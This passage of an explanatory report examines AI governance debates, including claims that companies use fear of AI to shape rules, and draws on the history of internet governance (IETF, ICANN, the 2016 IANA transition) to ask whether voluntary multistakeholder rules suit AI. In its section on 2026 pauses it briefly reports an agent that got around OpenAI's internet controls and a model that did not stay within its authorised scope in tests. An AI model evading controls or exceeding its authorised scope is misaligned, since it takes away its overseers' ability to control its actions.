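A commenter called Rubi made the most substantial objection to the paper itself, which was that it covered too much and ignored obvious counterarguments, especially on "differential technological development", the idea of building protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why this would be more feasible than a ban. A fairly simple answer is that a ban needs nearly everyone to comply, while a single laboratory can develop a vaccine. Cremer replied that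 the paper was meant to list open questions, and that nobody had supported the idea with enough peer-reviewed research to base policy on it. Rubi answered that pointing out unanswered questions about an idea is a way of arguing against it, so a critic should first check whether others have answered them.

Rubi also noted that Cremer and Kemp didn't explain how to include future generations in a democratic process. An assembly can include the poor, the young and people from other countries, but not people who haven't been born. Longtermists would say that those people have the most at stake. Cremer and Kemp could reply that future people haven't authorized philosophers to speak for them either.

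### Promise and danger as one sales pitch

In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything takes priority over any other use of the money. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, for instance, has defended the energy demands of data centres by saying that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change.

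In the institute's view, warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect. They make AI seem immensely powerful, which attracts investors and customers. They also make it seem that the United States must build it before China does, which wins the companies government support and has encouraged stricter export controls. In its 2015 launch announcement, OpenAI said in a single sentence that the possible benefits and damage of human-level AI were both hard to imagine.

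The institute finds a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on it, partly for fear that Japan would dominate AI, and got very little of what it wanted. The programme is a good example of national rivalry leading a government to spend money, but it is weaker evidence of what fear of extinction does, since that fear wasn't a reason for the programme.

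According to the AI Now Institute, people who know a particular field lose influence. It mentions a paper in *Nature* claiming that an automated laboratory had produced more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the team for missing systematic errors. Nurses and parents may understand a hospital or a classroom as well as those chemists understand materials, but politicians who believe that AI will soon transform everything are less likely to ask them about it.

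Hanna and Bender (2025) make a similar case more bluntly in *The Myth of AGI*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. They regard AGI as a vague term that helps executives raise billions while avoiding responsibility for what they do now. They cite the Stargate data-centre project and a House of Representatives vote to stop states from regulating AI for ten years as examples of its effect on policy.

The second example counts against treating promise and danger as one argument, though both may have attracted investors. Hopes for AGI may well have helped the ban on state rules pass the House, but people who feared AI were among its opponents. Amodei attacked the ban in the New York Times in June 2025, and the Senate removed it from the bill a month later by 99 votes to 1.

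The argument also depends on AI's power being exaggerated. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that talk of AGI concealed how shallow existing models were. That was a reasonable view of many products at the time, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since made it hard to defend in the case of hacking.

### Three texts and the policies they favour

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev asked how such accounts of the future limit the policies people consider. They compared one text from each of three groups: MIRI for those who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and DAIR, where Hanna is director of research, for those who focus on present injustice.

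| Text | Future without the right action | Favoured policy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, "The Problem" (2025) | Superintelligence wipes out humanity | An international halt, with a global "off switch" | Governments acting together |
| Andreessen, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) | Stagnation | As little regulation as possible | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| DAIR, "Research Philosophy" (2022) | Technology deepens existing inequality | Research led by communities, and the right to refuse harmful systems | The people whom the technology affects |

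The comparison explains why the three groups don't address each other's concerns. Paying community members for their part in research looks irrelevant to someone who accepts MIRI's account, while DAIR sees an off switch controlled by powerful governments as leaving the original problem in place.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three accounts are deterministic, meaning that each treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. "Deterministic" seems too strong, because MIRI's warning is conditional, like a doctor's warning that an appendix will burst without an operation. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that critical scholars believe regulation is futile, but later describe them as supporting regulation and influencing the European AI Act.

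They prefer what they call pragmatic governance, in which officials record the harm that AI systems do, test policies on a small scale and revise them. They would give injured people clearer ways to complain and obtain compensation. In response to the fear of extinction, they argue that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They concede that this might not work if the first catastrophe caused extinction. The July attack fits their approach fairly well because it was a serious failure that left time to learn.

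Three texts can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they didn't study how such ideas reach policymakers. Mueller doesn't fit any of their groups. He trusts markets but doesn't share Andreessen's belief in a coming age of abundance.

### Do companies use fear to shape the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 1971 George Stigler argued that firms often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. If a licence for an AI model cost $20 million, a company with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on the licence, while a start-up with annual sales of $40 million would spend half.

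If AI companies use fear in this way, one would expect them to support rules that hurt small rivals more than themselves, prefer unenforceable promises, resist laws that bind them, and give up nothing valuable in response to the danger.

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 and 2024 fits this pattern. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later lobbied against a minor safety provision. The timing matches OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill applied only to the most expensive models, so it would have bound OpenAI and spared most start-ups.

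Anthropic's case is harder to judge. The three state disclosure laws it supported are aimed at large developers, so they do little to keep small ones out. Supporting them also committed Anthropic to little new work, because it already published the kind of safety plans they require. But Anthropic later asked for the government to have the power to block models, which officials could use against Anthropic itself.

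Some of the best-funded opposition to AI rules has come from people who reject the fear of extinction. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

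The White House accord of 29 September fits the theory of strategic fear better. No court can enforce the promises that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made in it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. He was the only other signatory, so Congress, trade unions and consumer groups had no part in it. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to AI developers, did not sign it, though Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration in November. But an unenforceable promise also suits a company that sees no danger and wants to avoid a law, so the accord isn't good evidence that anyone was using fear.

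The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that companies sometimes accept a cost:

- **February:** Anthropic weakened its own commitment. Semafor reported that it had dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.
- **August:** Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
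- **September:** After an agent got around OpenAI's internet controls, the company announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI shelved a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which is hard to explain if the warnings are only advertising. But the company also had ordinary commercial reasons, since customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits and a senator had just opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The delay also appears to have been short, because a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, led ARC Prize's results by late November.

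OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. In March 2025 it had asked the White House for relief from state rules. The new request may not be a change of position, because a national law can either add to state laws or replace them. The details of any bill will therefore matter more than the request.

The claim that "the companies" use fear to write the rules groups together firms that behave differently. It describes OpenAI in 2024 reasonably well and Anthropic in 2026 only in part, but not Meta or Andreessen Horowitz, which have mostly argued against restrictions without appealing to fear. Public conduct is also limited evidence of motive. Historians know what tobacco executives privately believed about smoking because courts forced their companies to release internal documents, and nobody has comparable records from the AI companies.

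### What a motive can and can't show

Even a company that did exploit fear could be right about the danger. Its financial interest is a reason to seek an independent assessment rather than to dismiss the warning.

The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose that a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. She believes that a company would warn her with 90% probability if the danger were real, and with 60% probability if it were not. After a warning, her estimate should be

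(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

If she thinks the company would warn her 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, her estimate should stay at 10%. Self-interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning would be evidence against the danger only if the company were more likely to issue it when the danger wasn't real.

Policymakers can also listen to people with less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares had vested, according to NDTV. Financial interest is a poor explanation for their warnings. Some of the people giving such warnings do belong to the small intellectual circle that Cremer and Kemp describe, which is a reason to consult experts outside it too.

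If the danger is real, the conflict of interest becomes more serious, because a company that profits from risking a catastrophe is a poor judge of how much risk is acceptable. Critics of corporate power therefore don't need to deny the extinction scenario, and accepting it may strengthen their case for outside control.

### Where the critics part company

Mueller and the AI Now Institute both distrust talk of AGI and dislike the export controls that go with it, but they disagree about who should control the technology. Mueller regards "AI governance" as simply digital governance and would rely mostly on competition, courts and existing regulators. The AI Now Institute thinks US administrations of both parties have done far too much to help AI companies and far too little to restrain them.

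Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first. Under Mueller's approach, the medical regulator would check it as it checks other devices, patients could sue over mistakes, and the hospital would otherwise be free to choose. The AI Now Institute would want nurses to have a real say in whether the hospital used it. The difference matters most when a program is legal and profitable but the people who work with it think it is bad for patients.

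Both sides can cite cases of regulatory capture. For forty years, until Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, the American agency that licensed airlines admitted no new major carriers. Someone with Mueller's views would say this is what happens when a government creates a powerful licensing body. But the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Critics of corporate power would conclude that a regulator needs enough money and staff to do the work itself.

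The two groups could easily join forces against a licensing scheme that the largest AI companies had helped to write. They would probably split over a proposal for an independent public agency with the power to inspect those companies and block releases. Mueller would see the agency as a step towards state control of computing, while many critics of corporate power would consider it overdue. Cremer and Kemp share some of both groups' fears, and would want to know whether ordinary citizens had any say in how the agency used its powers.

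## How is the internet governed without a central authority?

Mueller wouldn't trust a powerful public agency with AI, and he doesn't expect rival governments to agree on a treaty. His best evidence for an alternative is the internet. No single government or company runs it, yet a phone in Nairobi can load a page from a server in Oslo. His 2025 book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* describes how the United States gave up its special role in the internet's central registries. According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, he thinks this history has lessons for AI.

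### Names, numbers and protocols

When someone types "www.gatech.edu" into a browser, the computer has to find the numerical address for that name. It usually sends a query to a resolver, often one run by the internet provider. The resolver queries one of the root servers, which list only the servers for each top-level domain, such as .edu or .fr. The root server refers the resolver to the .edu servers, and they refer it to Georgia Tech's own server, which supplies the address. Resolvers store answers for a while, so they seldom need to query the root servers.

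For this to work, a name has to lead to the same place for everyone, and two unrelated networks can't use the same public address. The machines at each end also need the same protocols, or rules for exchanging data. Three kinds of organisation look after these things:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the protocols. It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists.
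- Five regional registries give out addresses, each in its own part of the world. The older type of address has 32 bits, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, fewer than there are people. The newer type has 128 bits, enough for any foreseeable need.
- ICANN coordinates domain names. It is also responsible for the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the master lists behind the root servers, the registries' blocks of addresses and the protocols.

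Network owners make most other decisions. In the Internet Protocol Journal (2025), Leslie Daigle of the Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit security group, describes the internet as independently operated networks that cooperate voluntarily.

### How the IETF agreed on a standard

In 2014 an IETF working group began writing TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The IETF decides by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. Rough consensus means that the group has properly considered every serious objection, though it may not have satisfied everyone who raised one. To gauge it, the chairs often ask people at meetings to hum for or against a proposal. Humming shows roughly how strongly people feel without a count that somebody could win by filling the room. The chairs then check the result on the mailing list, so that people who can't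 travel have a say.

The most heated argument was about a method in older versions of TLS that let anyone with a website's private key decrypt recorded traffic later. A spy who stole the key could do this, but so could a bank inspecting traffic inside its own data centre. The group dropped the method. In 2016 a banking association asked it to reconsider, and others later proposed an optional form of inspection. At a meeting in London in March 2018, the chairs called for a hum on the latest proposal and found no consensus to pursue it. The IETF's steering group approved TLS 1.3 the same week, after 28 drafts.

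Engineers had meanwhile tested the drafts in real browsers and found that some firewalls cut off connections they didn't recognise, so the working group made the new version's opening messages look like the old one's. This is what IETF participants mean by "running code", the other half of their motto.

In a speech in The Hague, published online by the Internet Governance Project (2024), Mueller stressed that people at the IETF represent only themselves and that their ideas are supposed to succeed on merit. The banks' defeat fits that description. But browser makers, equipment manufacturers and cloud companies employ many of the engineers who write the drafts and pay for their time, so participants may not have equal influence even though they are equals on the mailing list.

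### Why networks follow the rules

Websites adopted TLS 1.3 without any law requiring it. It was faster and safer than the old version, and a server could offer both, so sites could upgrade without losing visitors. The banks' supporters were also free to turn to other standards bodies, and a European one published a variant that allowed inspection, but it never displaced TLS 1.3 on the public web.

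The pressure to conform is stronger for names. If the world had only 100 networks, all using one root, they could form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If 40 of them set up a rival root, and neither group could find the other's sites, only 780 + 1,770 = 2,550 pairs would remain. A network that left alone would lose all 99 of its partners, while one that left with 39 others would lose 60. The larger the departing group, the fewer partners each member loses. Mueller calls the common name space a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone.

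Voluntary adoption works badly when the benefit goes mostly to other people or arrives late. The IETF published IPv6, which uses 128-bit addresses, in the 1990s because IPv4 addresses were running out. About three decades later, only around half of Google's users connect over IPv6. The two systems can't communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 early usually has to keep paying for IPv4 too.

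Security between networks is even harder. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube at home by announcing a false route to the site. The company's provider passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. YouTube couldn't have prevented this by itself, because every network relies on its neighbours to reject false routes.

Daigle's answer is MANRS, a set of security practices that operators worked out together and adopt voluntarily. Participating operators filter out incorrect announcements, check that a network is entitled to the addresses it announces, and coordinate when something goes wrong. She reports that membership has grown and routing incidents have declined. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove MANRS caused the decline, and her organisation helps run the scheme.

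Her data on attacks also show why national borders and good conduct aren't enough. The alliance runs about 200 decoy computers that record unwanted traffic. Between April and August 2025, those in India logged 116,374 incidents from 75 networks in Pakistan, in a campaign that the alliance attributes to an espionage group. Nearly all the traffic came through ordinary telecom companies, which a defender can't block without cutting off their customers. In another campaign, against governments in Southeast Asia, 47% of the sessions came from European networks.

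### ICANN's difficult start

For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, maintained the internet's central lists with American research funding. By the mid-1990s companies were fighting over valuable names, and engineers had to make decisions about markets and trademarks. The Clinton administration didn't want national regulators or a treaty body to take over, so it asked the "internet community" to form a non-profit corporation. The result was ICANN, formed in 1998.

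Mueller described what followed in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*. Postel chose ICANN's first board partly in secret, and critics, including Mueller, demanded elections. ICANN delayed the elections and reduced the number of elected seats. In 2000, internet users elected several directors who disliked how ICANN worked, including Karl Auerbach, an American engineer, and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The other directors isolated them, and ICANN then abolished the elections. It instead offered working groups, advisory committees and comment periods, which let people participate but gave them little power.

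In 2002 ICANN's president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. They didn't, but the turmoil gave the United States a reason to stay. It had originally planned to withdraw by September 2000 and ended up staying sixteen years past that date.

### The world summit and the Tunis Agenda

At the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations meeting held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, other governments objected to one state supervising a global resource. Many held that only governments could make public policy for the internet. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry, recalls in the Internet Protocol Journal that the United States apparently refused to consider any change to its role.

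The summit's final text, the Tunis Agenda, was a compromise that gave states authority over public policy and left day-to-day technical matters largely to the private sector. But a single decision can involve both policy and technical matters. In 2005 ICANN provisionally accepted a new top-level domain for pornography, .xxx. Technically, this meant adding one entry to a list, but after complaints from conservative groups, the US Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay. Other governments also objected, and ICANN rejected the domain in 2007. A review panel later found that ICANN had broken its own rules, though the panel could only recommend a remedy. The domain went live in 2011.

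The Tunis Agenda also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners meet every year. Its mandate, quoted in part by the internet industry website CircleID (2020), includes helping international bodies talk to one another and discussing issues that none of them covers. The forum cannot make binding decisions.

Huston thinks the IGF lost its main purpose once the United States gave up oversight of ICANN, though he credits it with teaching governments that the internet is a set of intertwined markets with no single operator. Joanna Kulesza, a law professor, is more sceptical. In CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), she writes that the UN made the forum permanent after its 2025 review but gave it no authority, and that governments make the important rules elsewhere.

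### How the United States let go

The deadlock lasted until two events made the American position hard to defend. At a telecommunications conference in Dubai in December 2012, American diplomats argued against giving governments more power over the internet, and other delegations pointed out that the US government already had such power. Six months later, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were monitoring. The agencies hadn't used ICANN to do it, as Mueller acknowledges, but few governments cared about the distinction.

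In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan. It ruled out any plan that replaced it with another government or an intergovernmental body. A month later Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference that Mueller regards as the high point of the movement for self-governance. Speakers lined up separately for governments, business and civil society, and the lines took turns, so a minister might have to wait for an activist to speak.

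The US government had a contract with ICANN for the IANA work, which it could in theory have awarded to someone else, and it approved each change to the root, such as a new top-level domain. These powers, which were much less than control of the internet, ended when the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. ICANN set up an affiliate to do the work. The IETF and the regional registries have their own agreements with ICANN and can move their lists to another provider if the service is poor.

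The Commerce Department had also made better accountability a condition, and ICANN's managers and lawyers fought over it with the people who used its services. The new bylaws let ICANN's constituent groups reject its budget or strategic plan, remove individual directors or dismiss the whole board. An independent panel can now issue binding rulings when ICANN breaks its bylaws, which the panel could not do in the .xxx case. Governments still have no vote on the board, but they can advise it, and the board needs a 60% majority to reject advice that no government opposes.

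The strongest opposition came from Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans, who said that President Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China. A more reasonable version of their argument was that American supervision protected free speech from authoritarian governments. Congress had temporarily blocked funding for the transition, and four states sued to stop it, but a federal judge in Texas rejected their request on the last day. Mueller helped plan the transition, so he is not a neutral historian of it, but his answer to Cruz is still persuasive. He argues that an American veto gave other governments an excellent reason to demand one of their own.

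### Did independence work?

ICANN faced its first serious test in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to remove Russia's top-level domains after the invasion. ICANN refused, saying that it keeps the system running and doesn't take sides. Mueller takes this as evidence of neutrality, and an American government contractor would have found it harder to refuse. That neutrality also means ICANN does nothing about governments that censor their own citizens. In the Internet Governance Project's (2025) summary, Mueller's verdict is that the registries have been successfully kept out of geopolitical struggles.

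In 2019 a private equity firm agreed to buy the non-profit that runs .org, the domain many charities use, for more than $1.1 billion. Charities feared higher prices. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to do so. Most of the charities were delighted, but the episode showed that ICANN, as a Californian corporation, answers to Californian officials even though its bylaws refer to a global community.

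Voluntary cooperation gave AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry, little protection from a determined litigant. In 2021 AFRINIC tried to take back about six million addresses from a company that it accused of breaking its agreement. At $30 each, a plausible market price, they were worth about $180 million. The company sued in Mauritius, where AFRINIC has its headquarters, and a court froze the registry's bank accounts. AFRINIC then went without a working board for years, and in 2025 its receiver annulled an election after allegations of irregular votes.

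### The argument over "multistakeholder"

People usually call the way these organisations work "multistakeholder" governance. In his speech in The Hague, Mueller proposed dropping the word. He said nobody used it when they founded the IETF, the registries or ICANN, though they often spoke of "privatization". The internet community adopted it only during the world summit, because it appealed to diplomats. In his view, it conceals the radical way these bodies took authority away from states. The word describes who participates but doesn't specify who makes the decisions, which is what concerns him.

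| Body | Who can take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual | Participants by rough consensus, subject to approval by a steering group of engineers |
| Regional registries | Anyone interested in address policy | Participants by consensus; members elect the board |
| ICANN | Companies, users, technical experts and governments | A board on which governments have no vote |
| IGF | Anyone | Nobody, since it makes no binding decisions |
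| International Telecommunication Union | Governments, with companies and others in some of its work | Governments |

Alexander Klimburg of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies defended the idea of "stakeholders" in CircleID's *The Internet's Two Bodies*. He wrote that it had serious roots in the study of international relations, that diplomats were using the word by the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, and that it appeared repeatedly in the American papers behind ICANN. He thinks internet governance gets its legitimacy from the many different actors involved. He also thinks that discussion, like voting, can confer legitimacy, as theorists of deliberative democracy argue.

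Mueller replied on the Internet Governance Project's blog that participation means little unless participants can make decisions or hold decision-makers to account. He wrote that he had learned this from years of giving advice that ICANN was free to ignore. He accused Klimburg of approving of almost any document that contained the word, including an American cyber strategy that Mueller considers a blueprint for a digital cold war.

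In a second article, CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*, Klimburg made a more practical case for keeping the word "multistakeholder". China and other governments have begun to apply it to arrangements in which officials listen to everyone and then decide alone. If the internet's institutions abandon the word, those governments will be able to define it as they like. Klimburg also wants the institutions to attend UN talks they dislike, as the Red Cross attends any meeting that affects humanitarian law, because governments might otherwise undo decades of work without hearing from them.

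Mueller is more persuasive on description, since one word that fits both the IETF and a UN consultation does little to distinguish them. Klimburg is stronger on tactics and also corrects Mueller's history in places. Mueller says that a 1997 White House paper on electronic commerce supplied ICANN's design, but Klimburg points out that it discusses domain names only briefly, and that the details came in two papers the following year. Chris Buckridge takes a middle position on the registries' history in an article for RIPE Labs. Buckridge agrees that the IETF and the registries worked openly long before the word became popular, but adds that the summit's drafters had those bodies in mind when they adopted it.

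The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want non-state bodies to run the technical side of the internet and think governments are threatening this. They disagree about some of the evidence. Mueller cites NIS2, a European security directive, as an attempt to regulate root servers. The final text exempts them, though it imposes duties on other domain name companies. A paper from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests that neither needs a single model, because some tasks suit private bodies, some suit states and others suit a mixture.

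### Who has the time and money to take part?

Auerbach, the former elected director, rejects the word for a different reason. In comments under both of Klimburg's articles, he calls government by stakeholders oligarchy. He could claim several seats himself, as a technologist, a business owner and a holder of intellectual property, while most internet users have none. He says this is how companies captured ICANN, which regulates them. He would let only individuals vote. Klimburg replied that voting isn't the only source of legitimacy, and that groups earn their place by doing tedious work at lower levels. That fairly describes how people gain influence, but the process favours those whose employers pay them to do the work. Mueller admitted to Hendrix that the cost of taking part distorts the results.

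Huston criticizes corporate power outside governance meetings. He put the combined value of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at about $12 trillion in 2025 and concluded that the attempt to make private enterprise serve the public interest in communications had failed again. His earlier example is AT&T, which gained a monopoly over American telephone service early in the twentieth century by promising restraint and, he says, kept its word for no more than a decade.

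This is a serious criticism of American competition policy, but it applies less to ICANN, which has no authority over Amazon's prices or Meta's advertising. Huston himself asks whether internet governance or ordinary regulators failed. But the technical bodies matter less as the companies grow. Large content companies now store copies of popular material close to users and carry much of it over private networks, so less traffic crosses the shared internet that the registries and the IETF were meant to serve.

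The technical bodies can also be slow. Europe adopted its privacy law, the GDPR, in April 2016. The law plainly conflicted with ICANN's contracts, which required companies to publish the names and addresses of people who registered domains. ICANN did not issue temporary rules to fix this until May 2018, eight days before the law took effect.

### The return of the state

"Digital sovereignty" is the usual name for governments' efforts to regain control. Pohle (2023), in *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*, defines it broadly as the ability to make one's own decisions about digital technology and depend less on foreign suppliers. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, treat it more as a way of talking about politics than as a legal concept. That helps explain why very different governments use the phrase.

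Pohle and Santaniello (2024), in *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty*, argue that digital sovereignty increasingly challenges the multistakeholder idea, including in democracies that had long supported it. According to *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025), this trend became especially clear in 2016, when Europe adopted the GDPR, China passed its cybersecurity law and Americans elected Trump on a protectionist programme. The ICANN transition took place the same year, which complicates Mueller's account.

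In Europe, Pohle traces the demand for sovereignty to three kinds of dependence. Snowden showed Europeans that they relied on networks that foreign agencies could monitor. They also realised how few companies, mostly American, supplied their digital services. The rivalry between the United States and China then made them fear that others would decide how their economies developed. She sees the loss of faith in a "free and open internet" as a reasonable response to these discoveries, but doubts that sovereignty, which people associate with authority and control, is a good basis for protecting human rights.

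Mueller thinks the project can't succeed. He told Hendrix that asserting sovereignty won't give Europe its own technology industry, because chips, data and software come from everywhere, and that each country's restrictions provoke others to retaliate. He may be right about the consequences, but states can do a great deal without being self-sufficient, including fining companies, banning equipment and apps, and ordering providers to store data within their borders. Huston describes how a company that hosts domain names warned customers that Russia's regulator wanted them to move to approved Russian providers.

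Kulesza expects security agencies and prosecutors to gain the most. The UN's new cybercrime convention deals with access to data and cooperation across borders, which affects the companies that run the internet's infrastructure. She notes that the same problem may count as an "offence" in criminal law and as "abuse" in these companies' ICANN contracts, with different duties under each. Avri Doria, a former ICANN board member, is less pessimistic. In the Internet Protocol Journal, she argues that each new law creates work for the technical bodies, because somebody has to make it compatible with a functioning network.

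So far, states have asserted control mainly over data, companies and equipment, and much less over the root of the domain name system. The example of the 100 networks suggests that China, with more than a billion internet users, would lose less by leaving the common system than Estonia would. China filters what its citizens can reach, but it still uses the same root as everyone else. Russia passed a law in 2019 to prepare a national version of the domain name system, but it hasn't left the common one either.

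## Would internet-style governance work for AI?

States have mostly left the technical core of the internet to private bodies, and Mueller would like them to show similar restraint over AI. He wants to copy the internet's method of governance, not put ICANN in charge of AI. Under this method, the people who build and use a technology agree on shared rules, anyone can take part, and governments keep to ordinary law. It suits some of AI's problems well, but not the extinction risk that some people fear.

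### What the internet's example offers

No central office can know every way AI fails. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a UN News report that allAfrica (2026) republished. A nurse in Ibadan would notice that a chatbot misunderstands a question about medicine in Yoruba, but a safety team in San Francisco is unlikely to. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that risks can come from anywhere people use AI without understanding local conditions, not only from the most advanced laboratories.

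Voluntary standards have already worked in one part of AI. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to databases and other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, although no law required them to. Connecting 5 models to 200 tools separately would require programmers to write 5 × 200 = 1,000 connections, but a common protocol reduces this to 5 + 200 = 205 because each model and each tool needs to support it only once.

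Open participation would also let in groups such as trade unions and consumer organisations, which had no part in the White House accord.

The internet's institutions can also act as a check on states, and the export controls that cut off Anthropic's users in June 2026 are a good argument for such a check. ICANN was freer to keep Russia's domains running because it had become independent of Washington, but gaining that independence took eighteen years and required American consent. AI companies are ordinary firms subject to national law, so a standards body could not have protected Anthropic's customers.

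### How the two fields differ

| | The internet | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Need for interoperability | A network that can't exchange traffic with others is almost useless | A model is useful by itself, though agents and tools benefit from common protocols |
| Unique shared resource | One root for names and one pool of addresses | None |
| Ownership | More than 70,000 independently run networks | A handful of leading developers and even fewer chip suppliers |
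| Openness | Anyone can read and use the protocols | The best models are closed, but anyone can download slightly weaker ones |
| Cost of one actor's failure | Usually an outage that others can repair | Anything from a wrong answer to an attack on outsiders, and in the extinction scenario a permanent loss |

Domain names are a shared resource, and only one company can run .org. AI chips are scarce but not shared in this way. Two companies can train rival models on separate chips without speaking to each other, so they have much less reason to settle their differences.

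Concentrated ownership makes domination by a few companies more likely, but it also makes agreement easier, since five developers can all meet in one room, unlike 70,000 network operators. Routing security has improved slowly partly because so many operators have to act.

The most important difference between the internet and AI is how much harm a failure can do. Engineers built the internet to survive faults. Well over a thousand machines around the world answer queries to the root of the domain name system, so users hardly notice when one stops. Faults in AI can spread beyond the company that caused them, as Hugging Face discovered. Voluntary rules that work 99% of the time are excellent for delivering web pages, but they would be hopeless for a technology, if one exists, that could kill everyone in the remaining 1%.

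AI also reached diplomats in a different political climate. CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* says the internet reached them in the 1990s, when many governments thought globalisation would benefit everyone and were willing to give non-state groups a role, whereas AI has reached them at a time of open rivalry. The article describes the same pattern in earlier UN talks on information, which failed in 1948, at the start of the Cold War, and again in the 1980s, near its end. It still argues that AI governance can borrow from internet governance. A group within the Internet Governance Forum has been studying since 2021 how principles such as openness and bottom-up rule-making could apply to AI.

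### When do rivals cooperate?

Internet operators usually gain by following common rules, because a network that leaves the shared system can no longer reach most people. An AI developer, by contrast, may gain customers by ignoring a safety rule.

For example, suppose two companies have equally good models ready, and a safety test would take a month. A month of sales is worth $100 million, which they split if both sell their models. Each untested model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $20 billion, so the expected cost to others is $200 million per model.

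- If both companies skip the test, each earns $50 million that month.
- If only one skips it, that company earns $100 million and the other earns nothing.
- If both run the test, neither earns anything that month.

As in the pause game between two states, each company does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. But an agreement between the companies wouldn't help, because they are also better off if both skip than if both test. The expected loss of $400 million falls on outsiders. A standards body in which only developers had a say could vote unanimously against testing.

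Legal liability would change the result. If a company had to pay for its own accidents, skipping the test would cost it $200 million on average, twice the most it could earn. But a court can't collect more than the company owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue, so liability is weakest against the outcomes the existential-risk framing is about.

The web already has a voluntary rule that some AI developers have a reason to break. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Search engines mostly complied and sent visitors to the sites in return, but a company that collects text to train a model may send hardly any. In August 2025, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its program to get around such files, which Perplexity disputed. Earlier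 that year, the IETF had set up a working group on a standard way for website owners to state whether AI developers may use their pages, but the IETF can't make anyone follow the standard.

Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded an institute that inspects and grades their power stations. Each company knew that another accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. AI companies have a similar interest in one another's conduct. However, most of those utilities were regional monopolies, so a power station that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival. A government regulator could also shut a station down.

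Some people in the AI industry don't expect companies to manage AI alone. *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that 1,384 employees of AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, wrote the review for DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain.

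### Does AI reverse the internet's politics?

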